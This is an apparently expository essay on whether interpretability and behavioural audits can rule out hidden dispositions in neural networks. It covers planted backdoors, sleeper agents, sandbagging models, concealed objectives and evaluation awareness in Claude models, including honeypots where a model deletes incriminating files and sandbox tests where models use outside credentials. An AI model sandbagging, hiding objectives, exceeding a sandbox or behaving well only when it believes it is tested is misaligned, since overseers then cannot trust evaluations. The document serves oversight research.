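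$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log q}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples. For $q=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, $r$ is 5.

In image classifiers, these circuits were smaller and up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unusual pictures, so stability seems to help with new inputs. But the guarantee covers only small changes to the set of examples. With $r=5$, it would still hold if researchers replaced five long-standing users with new ones, but not if they replaced all of them. The guarantee also concerns which components the method selects, and a method can consistently leave out a component that matters only for new users.

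Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, test the second premise more directly. They trained small transformers to match closing brackets with opening ones. They simplified the numbers that determine which positions the second attention layer draws information from, keeping only the directions along which these numbers varied most. With four directions left, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

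Removing the discarded directions had almost no effect on familiar inputs, which is the kind of evidence researchers use to show that something is unused, yet the network needed those directions on new inputs. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, though the gaps were smaller where many local clues contributed to a prediction. A different simplification, which made each position attend to only one other, failed in the opposite direction. It did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, and matched it on the other inputs.

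### A bias that short prompts did not reveal

The condition missing from a test can be ordinary. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants, using résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With short prompts, the interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less in four open models. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Across all their tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

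The effect of context was hard to predict. With Meta's company description in the prompt, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

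Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. For each layer, they found a direction $u$ that separated the average activations for Black and white applicants, and another for gender. They replaced each activation $v$ with

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If the averages were 3 and 1, for example, every applicant would get a position of 2. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1.

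This experiment is evidence both for and against the argument from untested inputs. It supports the argument because a null result on short prompts did not predict what the models would do with longer ones. A null result from editing activations could have been equally misleading. In settings with little bias to begin with, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points, so researchers who had tried it only there might have concluded that the models made almost no use of race.

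The representation itself, however, carried over well. The researchers found their directions using short artificial scenarios, but the edit worked on real résumés with realistic company descriptions, even when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. So once researchers know where a network represents a variable, they may be able to use that knowledge in contexts they did not study. But Karvonen and Marks note that an earlier team removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models, and that its results carried over poorly from one prompt template to another.

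### Planted dispositions

Nobody knows how many dispositions an audit of an ordinary network has missed. Researchers can measure the miss rate by planting a disposition in a network and asking someone else to find it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others trained language models to behave deceptively when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that this behaviour could survive safety training. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective.

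In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

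With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined activations did worse than the best tool, though some improved on chat for the models that were easiest to audit. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training.

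By the same calculation as before, if an audit that catches 58% of dispositions finds nothing, and a network without the disposition always passes, a 10% probability that the network has the disposition falls to about 4.5%. If the audit catches only 22.2%, the probability falls to about 8.0%. Both calculations overstate how informative the audits would be in real use, because nobody would know which of the agent's ten guesses to believe.

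One behaviour in the benchmark closely resembles a recommender that treats new users differently. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no tool that examined activations helped. Three of those tools took their activations from 50 general prompts, which may explain why they failed if none of the prompts included a claim to work at Anthropic. The agent did find the behaviour with a tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

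An audit can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to identify models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A rival team trained two models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password, and three benign models to have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the odd habits also triggered them. When the auditors could train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly.

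Auditors can fail even when they have examples in which the disposition was active. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models, and gave an auditing agent ten answers from each model that showed its bias. Across 163 models, the agent described the racial bias best and the age bias worst. Adding a direction for "honesty" to the activations helped the agent find the racial bias but made it worse at finding the age bias. The agent's success was correlated with how much of their original ability the models retained, but the study does not show that one caused the other.

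In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted simple decision rules in 720 models. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car using up to four of ten listed facts. An agent saw ten decisions and one interpretability tool's output on the same ten inputs, then had to predict the model's other decisions. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other methods gave no reliable benefit, and their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them.

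It is unclear how well these rates apply to dispositions that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would make planted behaviours easier to find. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that their rival team's models may have been harder to catch than models with accidental dispositions, because the team designed them to fool the auditors. Cryptographers have even proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

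### Traces of a disposition before behaviour changes

One reply to the argument from untested inputs is that a disposition may leave traces inside the network before it changes any decision. Suppose the gate in the recommender opens gradually:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

where $a$ is −5 for a long-standing user and 5 for a new one. Changing the forecast from −1 to 1 changes a new user's score by about 1.99. For a long-standing user, the change is about 0.013, too small to reorder most items but easy to measure in a network that gives the same output every time. Researchers who measured scores instead of rankings would discover the dependence without testing a single new user.

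This works only if the gate never closes completely. If the network computed $g=\max(0,a)$ instead, the effect for long-standing users would be exactly zero. Researchers also need a way to tell which small effects could become large. A network may contain thousands of harmless dependencies of the same size, and researchers can't tell from the value 0.013 what happens when the gate opens.

Internal evidence can also suggest what to test next. One of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared when a user discussed specific legislation. On one model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often label. The autoencoder picked out features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy and the scepticism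 appeared. Across the whole benchmark, however, the tool gave little benefit.

Zhong and colleagues derived a limit on how much such evidence can improve predictions. Let $I$ be the information that a tool's output carries about a network's decision on a new input, beyond what the observed decisions and any explanation already provide. The tool can raise the best predictor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$. A gain of 10 percentage points therefore needs at least 0.02 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a tool's output on long-standing users carries no extra information about decisions for new users, it cannot improve predictions of those decisions.

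### Setting the condition from inside

Researchers may not need to find the input that triggers a disposition if they can set the network's representation of the trigger. In the gated rule, they could take a long-standing user, set $g$ to 1 and switch the forecast. The score would change by 2, which would show that it can depend on the forecast without testing a new user. Researchers have used the same idea to suppress a language model's representation of being tested.

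If a disposition depends on a condition that holds for one input in a million, random sampling needs about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of including one where it holds. Setting the network's representation of the condition can avoid much of this search, since it takes one intervention on each test input. The hiring study gives some reason to expect this to work across contexts, because directions from artificial scenarios had the intended effect on real résumés.

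But researchers have to know which condition to set and where the network represents it. The disposition may also need several conditions at once. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to try. If researchers set the wrong conditions, or set only one of the network's two copies of a condition, they get another null result without having tested the real trigger.

A positive result shows that the later layers would respond to the altered activations, but perhaps no real input produces those activations. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, adding an "honesty" direction often made models admit to misalignment that they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Researchers who find an effect this way should look for a real input that produces it, because until they find one, they know only that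 part of the pathway exists.

Further training can also sometimes replace a trigger. In the sandbagging game, training on one correct answer from a test restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that test without the password. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that begin underperforming on their own. The method requires a correct answer to train on, which exists for a mathematics question but has no obvious equivalent for a hidden tendency to influence someone's politics.

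### What the training history can add

The calculation with 10,000 tests started from a probability of 10%, but researchers who know how a network was trained may have good reasons to start from a different one. If they start from 1%, the same tests only lower the probability of a disposition that appears on one input in a million to about 0.99%. Nearly all of their confidence that the disposition is absent then comes from what they knew before testing.

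A path-specific objective is one reason to start with a lower probability that the network has the disposition, because it removes the direct reward for influencing the protected variable. Researchers can also ask how the network could have learned such a rare trigger. If a condition held in one of every million training examples, a network trained on 10 million examples could have learned to respond to it from only about ten. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a special rule for so few cases, but an attacker could add as many examples as the rule required.

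This reasoning does not work for conditions that are rare in training but common in use. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent failed because it had learned a general rule, not a special one for that case. A recommender could similarly have learned a general preference for inflammatory items that causes harm only when it serves a different kind of user. To rely on training history, researchers therefore need a trustworthy record of the data and objectives from every stage, including any earlier training on raw clicks. They also need to compare the training inputs with those the network will receive in use.

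The weight researchers give to an audit should also depend on how the network was trained. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was more than twice as high for the kind of training that was easiest to audit as for the hardest. A null result is therefore stronger evidence of absence for a network trained in the easiest way.

### Nanda's argument about proving a negative

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies the internals of AI models, made a broader version of the argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He accepts that researchers can find evidence for or against a hypothesis about a network. But he thinks it would be extremely hard to prove rigorously that a network contains no circuit for deception, because researchers could have missed it. He also asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. His doubts are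 about methods people are likely to develop without a major breakthrough, and he says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. This is a good reply in principle because researchers would no longer have to show that the remaining 0.1% was harmless. The bracket experiments suggest that the reduced model might perform worse on new inputs, but that would not be a hidden disposition.

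Reaching 99.9% is difficult. Another participant in the discussion said they knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it addressed. Another objection concerned how people measure understanding. A sparse autoencoder may reproduce most of a model's activations using labelled features, but the exact strengths of those features can carry information the labels omit. Running the "understood" part could then preserve the disposition researchers meant to remove.

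Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write that a safety guarantee based on incomplete understanding may fail without warning. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes his team's move from trying to understand models completely to methods it can test on practical safety problems. He still considers interpretability useful as one of several imperfect safeguards. It is also hard to prove with behavioural tests that a disposition is absent, so his argument is not a reason to rely on them alone.

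A second audit adds less when it misses the same dispositions as the first. Suppose two audits each catch half of all dispositions and neither finds anything. If their misses are independent, a 10% probability that the model has the disposition falls to about 2.7%. If they miss exactly the same cases, it falls only to 5.3%, as it would after one audit. *AuditBench* found some independence between auditing methods. With summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, the auditing agent discovered in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for a behaviour that involved withholding information to protect animals, adding the summaries reduced the agent's successes from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

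## What have these tests found in trained agents and language models?

Researchers have used probes and interventions to study a game-playing agent that predicts the effects of its own moves, and language models that represent whether they are being tested. Such experiments can show that a network's decisions depend on a represented variable, or put an upper limit on how much they depend on it. Some experiments do neither, often because it is unclear whether the intervention changed the whole representation.

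### An agent that represents its effects on its surroundings

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of how the game works or any instruction to plan. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 grid and updates them three times before each move.

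Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board, so the network must have already computed much of this information. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved during the wait, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

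To find out whether the agent acts on these predictions, they built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and adding it to a square's activations $g$,

$$g'=g+w_k,$$

pushes the representation towards that answer. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from probes with random weights.

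| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent's pushes clearly depend on the network's representation of where a box will go, because changing that representation changes where the agent pushes the box, in the direction the researchers intended. The evidence is weakest for box representations in the first layer, where random vectors succeeded nearly a third of the time. The percentages don't measure how much the agent relies on its plan in normal play, since an added vector may be stronger than any the network produces itself.

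*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) supports the main result with a network of the same design. Of the probes the paper tested, the one for future box movements had the strongest causal effect on the agent's actions. The two studies differ over how the network plans. Bush and colleagues saw signs that it searches forward from boxes and backward from targets, and that it replaces bad plans with better ones. The other study found very limited evidence of search and no mechanism that compares the value of different plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later read the plan directly from individual channels of the network, without a probe.

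The Sokoban result is relevant to the recommender because it shows that a network can learn to forecast its own effects, and to act on the forecast, without anyone designing it to. But the Sokoban agent earns reward for getting boxes onto targets, so its objective favours acting on the forecast. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the objective doesn't favour this.

### What a negative result in Sokoban would need

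Suppose designers train another Sokoban agent with a path-specific objective that gives it no reward for moving one fragile box. They want to show that the agent's moves do not depend on its forecast for that box.

The designers would have to change the forecast in all three layers after every update, because each layer carries the plan and the network keeps updating it. They would then have to check with new probes that the old forecast was gone. They would also need levels where the forecast could make a difference, such as a choice between two equally short routes, only one of which moves the fragile box. Finally, they would need to make the same change to the forecast for an ordinary box and confirm that the agent's route changes. Otherwise, an unchanged route in the fragile-box test might only mean that the intervention was too weak.

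The number of levels also limits what a null result can rule out. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions. If the agent's route stayed the same in all 200, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of levels in which the forecast matters. If the eight versions of a design always gave the same result, there would be only 25 independent tests and the bound would be about 11%. An intervention that works 80.6% of the time on ordinary boxes would also miss about a fifth of the cases in which the forecast matters, which raises the bound to 14%.

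### A language model's belief that it is in a test

Developers test language models to predict how the models will behave in ordinary use. The prediction fails if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". We can call the model's internal representation that it is being tested a "belief" without assuming anything about consciousness.

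A model's belief that it is being tested is a natural protected variable, because the model's good conduct should not depend on it. The model may still use the belief for other purposes, such as answering truthfully when someone asks whether a conversation looks like a test.

Behavioural tests are poorly suited to detecting this dependence. The model's belief that it is being tested works like the gate $g$ in the earlier recommender, and convincing signs of a test set that gate the same way on every test input. Researchers can try to reverse the setting by suppressing the belief inside the network, then measure the model's behaviour again.

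### Suppressing the belief in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried this before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, describes 14 directions in the activations that might represent or support awareness of a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder. Six of these had labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four, including one labeled "fake or suspicious content", had grown more active on tests of misconduct during training. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that features of this kind became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

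The last four directions came from pairs of opposed prompts. For example, the researchers took the model's activations on the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted its activations on "The following is a real scenario."

They then pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every position in the text. A weak push had no visible effect and a strong one produced nonsense, so they tuned the strength for the largest effect that didn't seriously damage the model's answers. They discarded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

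The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company that has been sharing confidential techniques with students, and the model could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Two other tests concerned financial crime and research sabotage.

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misconduct, unaltered model | Misconduct with a direction suppressed |
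|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test in the honeypots. Ten random autoencoder features, applied at the same strength, reduced these mentions less and never led to misconduct. This is good evidence that the misconduct did not come from general damage to the model. Random word choice does not explain it either, because Anthropic had the model pick the most probable next word every time.

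The honeypots show that the model's conduct depended on some of the suppressed directions. In the honeypot about confidential techniques, the unaltered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. After the researchers suppressed the direction that contrasts a test with a conversation, the model deleted them. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that a belief the model never expressed had affected its original answer. But the altered model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that the suppression may have impaired its reasoning.

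The model's good conduct may depend on the belief that it is being tested more than the highest rate of misconduct, 8% to 9%, indicates, because each experiment suppressed only one direction and the belief may have survived in others. The zero rate of financial crime doesn't show whether good conduct depends on the belief, or limit how much it could. The model seldom mentioned a test in those scenarios, which suggests that the belief was seldom active and that there may have been little to suppress.

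Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios, more than Sonnet 4.5 did with any direction suppressed. Suppression had a larger effect on a snapshot from earlier in Sonnet 4.5's training. The snapshot stopped mentioning tests when almost any of the directions was suppressed, and in some cases it misbehaved in the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement in Sonnet 4.5's conduct but not all of it. The comparison is better evidence for "some" than for "not all", because "not all" assumes that suppression removed most of the influence of the model's belief that it was being tested.

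In another experiment, an AI auditor held long conversations with the model to draw out bad behaviour. With some directions suppressed, the model followed harmful instructions more readily, and the strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. The model did not start pursuing harmful goals without prompting.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" in the model's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and with attempts at misuse. Suppression had limited effects on other tests.

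Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may help with misuse more often in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse in general, in which case it would also do this with real users. Mowshowitz comments that it should not be very hard to find out which is right. One way would be to suppress the same directions on misuse attempts that the model takes to be real. If it then refuses less often, the directions must represent something more general than a belief about tests.

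He also reports that suppression made Opus 4.6 mention tests less but, at least under some conditions, had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. If that awareness was still present, the limited effects on other tests do not show how large its influence could be.

How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of whether it believes it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that the UK AI Security Institute obtained for two Claude models. Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases and identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards. The newer Opus 4.6 mentioned it in 2.3% of cases but identified 45.5% when asked, so counting mentions alone would have made it seem less aware than Opus 4.5.

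Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Even a modest effect means that the model's behavior depends somewhat on this distinction. To bound that dependence, researchers would need a margin of error and evidence that they had changed the whole representation.

The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that their outputs expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

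For the same release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may respect restrictions more, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test. These rates don't show whether, or how much, its restraint depends on believing that it is being tested.

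### Evidence from open models

Outside researchers can examine the activations of models whose weights are public. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", to find a direction in the activations at each layer of six such models. It then used these directions to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was above 0.7 at each model's best layer but fell below 0.5 at several other layers.

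The direction barely predicted whether a model would mention a test. Its correlation with these mentions stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model, and was mostly no stronger than for random directions. Yet steering activations towards the test side made three of the four steered models, Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models, mention tests more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by at most about 0.7 points for the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 for the larger one, and the effect varied with the layer and steering strength. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the average, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers already scored 0, so it had almost no room to fall. Strong steering sometimes made one model return empty answers.

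This experiment shows that what the models write about tests can depend on the direction. It did not measure their behavior, which is what matters for a safety test, so it does not show whether their behavior depends on the direction or put a limit on how much it could.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 35 open models complied with harmful requests under different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If models behave better when they believe they are being tested, that could explain the first drop, but it doesn't easily explain why the opposite statement had nearly the same effect. Perhaps either statement makes a model more cautious.

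The results depended heavily on how the researchers scored the answers. When an AI judge scored them, 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing differed significantly from the plain request. A keyword search found a difference in only one.

Nayan and colleagues also found that several models were recognising the format of a test. When they varied format and purpose separately, the AUROC for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508. A direction that separates tests from ordinary chats may therefore carry information about formatting, and suppressing it may not change the model's belief that it is being tested. In two small Gemma 3 models, however, the internal signal persisted after rewording, with probes scoring above 0.98. Steering several layers at once changed the results on three tasks, while steering along random directions did not. This is evidence that the results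 depend on the steered directions, but it does not establish what those directions represent.

Suppression can detect a dependence that researchers have planted. Donnelly and colleagues describe a model that Tim Hua and others trained to add type hints (optional labels in computer code) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering the model towards ordinary use made it add them less often. Any null result from suppression needs a check like this to show that the method can detect a dependence when one exists.

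Donnelly and colleagues used a different sign of awareness to test whether current tools can find an unspoken belief. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to discuss the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign tracked the belief fairly well. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the prompt described the interaction as an evaluation.

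The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the words an activation makes more likely, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None worked reliably. The tools were at some disadvantage because the researchers had fitted them to the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents tests. Even so, a probe's failure to find the belief after suppression is weak evidence that the belief is gone.

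Other experiments changed the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. Knecht and others (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, inserted or removed remarks about being tested and found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Schoen and others (2025) had found that similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. A small effect shows only that the written remark has little influence, since a model can internally represent that it is being tested without writing it down.

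### When a direction for awareness overlaps with one for refusal

The main difficulty in all the suppression experiments is that a direction meant to represent awareness of a test may also represent something else that affects behavior. In many chat models, for example, a single direction largely controls whether the model refuses a request. If the awareness and refusal directions overlap, suppressing awareness also weakens refusal directly, so behavior can change even if the model's belief that it is being tested has no influence on it.

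For example, let $t$ be the strength of the belief and $r$ the tendency to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever $r>0$ and never uses $t$. On some harmful request, $t=3$ and $r=1$, so it refuses. The researchers' direction for awareness is slightly off, at $v=(0.96,\,0.28)$ instead of $(1,0)$. Subtracting $4v$ gives

$$(t,r)=(3-3.84,\;1-1.12)=(-0.84,\,-0.12),$$

and the model complies. The researchers would conclude that it had refused because it believed it was in a test, although the belief played no part.

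An overlap can also hide a dependence. Suppose another model refuses when $r+0.3t>0.5$, and that $t=3$ and $r=0$, so the sum is 0.9. Lowering $t$ alone to −0.84 would bring the sum to about −0.25, and the model would comply. But if the researchers' direction is $(0.96,\,-0.28)$ in $(t,\,r)$ coordinates, subtracting four times that direction lowers $t$ to −0.84 and also raises $r$ to 1.12. The sum is then about 0.87, and the model still refuses.

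Random directions are a poor control for overlap with refusal. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, a random direction has an average overlap of about 0.011 with any given direction, so it will barely overlap with the refusal direction. Using random features as a control, as Anthropic did, addresses the objection that any strong intervention causes misconduct, but not the objection that the chosen directions contained some representation of ethical behaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither its prompts nor its feature labels mention good or bad conduct, but says it can't rule it out. A better control would be a direction that is unrelated to tests but overlaps equally with refusal.

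### Separating awareness from refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues tried to measure how much of the effect passes through each route in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026). They worked mainly with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with about 1.8 million neurons in its MLP blocks. They found sentences in the model's written reasoning that mentioned a test, and ranked neurons by how much their values differed between those sentences and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed each of the highest-ranked neurons at the average value it had outside those sentences.

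Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced mentions of tests from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4% in every combination of model and test. Holding the same number of random neurons fixed in the same layers had little effect. The model also refused fewer harmful requests.

Interventions that change a model's conduct by similar amounts can have very different effects on what it writes about tests. On one set of harmful tasks, ordinary steering away from a test direction lowered the refusal rate from 31.0% to 23.1%, but mentions of tests fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered refusals to 22.3% and mentions to 1.5%.

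Feng and colleagues distinguish three routes from the neurons to refusal. The model may refuse less because its reasoning no longer mentions a test, because its unspoken belief is weaker, or because the neurons themselves push the activations towards refusal. To isolate the last route, they repeated the intervention but kept each MLP block's original output along the refusal direction. If $\Delta$ is the change that the intervention makes to the block's output and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they applied only

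$$\Delta-(\hat r\cdot\Delta)\,\hat r.$$

On 440 harmful requests, with three answers to each, the unaltered model refused 59.7% of the time. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered this to 54.0%, and also keeping the refusal component raised it to 57.3%. The 3.3-point difference between the last two figures measures the neurons' direct effect on refusal. The researchers divided the remaining 2.4 points of the fall between answers whose reasoning had originally mentioned a test and those whose reasoning had not.

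| Part of the fall in refusals | Share with 10,000 neurons fixed | Range across the sizes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning originally mentioned a test | 4% | 4% to 10% |
| Reasoning did not mention a test | 39% | 39% to 47% |
| Neurons' direct push towards refusal | 57% | 48% to 57% |

The missing text therefore explains little of the fall in refusals. Another comparison supports this. Among requests where the model's reasoning did not mention a test before or after the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing random neurons lowered them to 54.5%.

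The middle row is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the contribution of the unspoken belief, because other internal changes could also have lowered refusals in those answers. The bound is loose: with 10,000 neurons fixed, its 95% interval runs from 16% to 62% of the 5.7-percentage-point fall in refusals. It also applies only to the amount by which the intervention weakened the belief. A probe for the belief gave lower scores after the intervention, but the researchers did not show that the belief was gone. With 30,000 neurons fixed, fixing random neurons lowered the probe's score on the prompts by more than half as much as fixing the chosen ones did.

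A deeper problem is that the direct push may be an effect of the belief. Suppose a neuron becomes active because the model has recognised a test, and its output moves the activations towards both the word "test" and refusal. The model then refuses partly because it has recognised a test, which is the dependence that developers worry about. Yet the method counts this effect in the last row. If the neuron instead responds to anything suspicious, the same push would also occur with real users and would be harmless. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the harmful request the same, and see whether the neuron's activity changes.

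The experiment shows that refusal in QwQ-32B depends on these neurons. It puts a bound on the influence of an unspoken belief only if that influence does not include the neurons' effect in promoting refusal.

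## Can any method rule out dependence on every input?

All the experiments so far ran a network on a limited number of inputs. Formal verification uses the network's weights to prove claims about every input in a region, even if there are infinitely many. In a small network, it can prove that changing one input variable never changes the decision. But a recommender's forecast $z$ isn't an input variable, and this is a harder problem for verification than network size.

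### Proving that an input never matters

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, set out to certify that a classifier ignores a sensitive input such as age. Let $s$ be the sensitive input, $x$ the other inputs and $f$ the network's answer. They want to prove that

$$f(x,s_1)=f(x,s_2)\quad\text{for all }x,\,s_1,\,s_2.$$

The simplest proof works backwards from the network's answers. For each possible answer, it finds every combination of inputs that produces it, removes the sensitive input from each combination, and checks whether the sets for different answers overlap. Suppose a lender's network refuses credit to everyone over 60 who asks for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. Without the ages, the refused requests are those above 10,000, and the approved requests can be of any size. The two sets overlap above 10,000,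 so age matters there. They don't overlap at or below 10,000, which proves age never matters for those requests.

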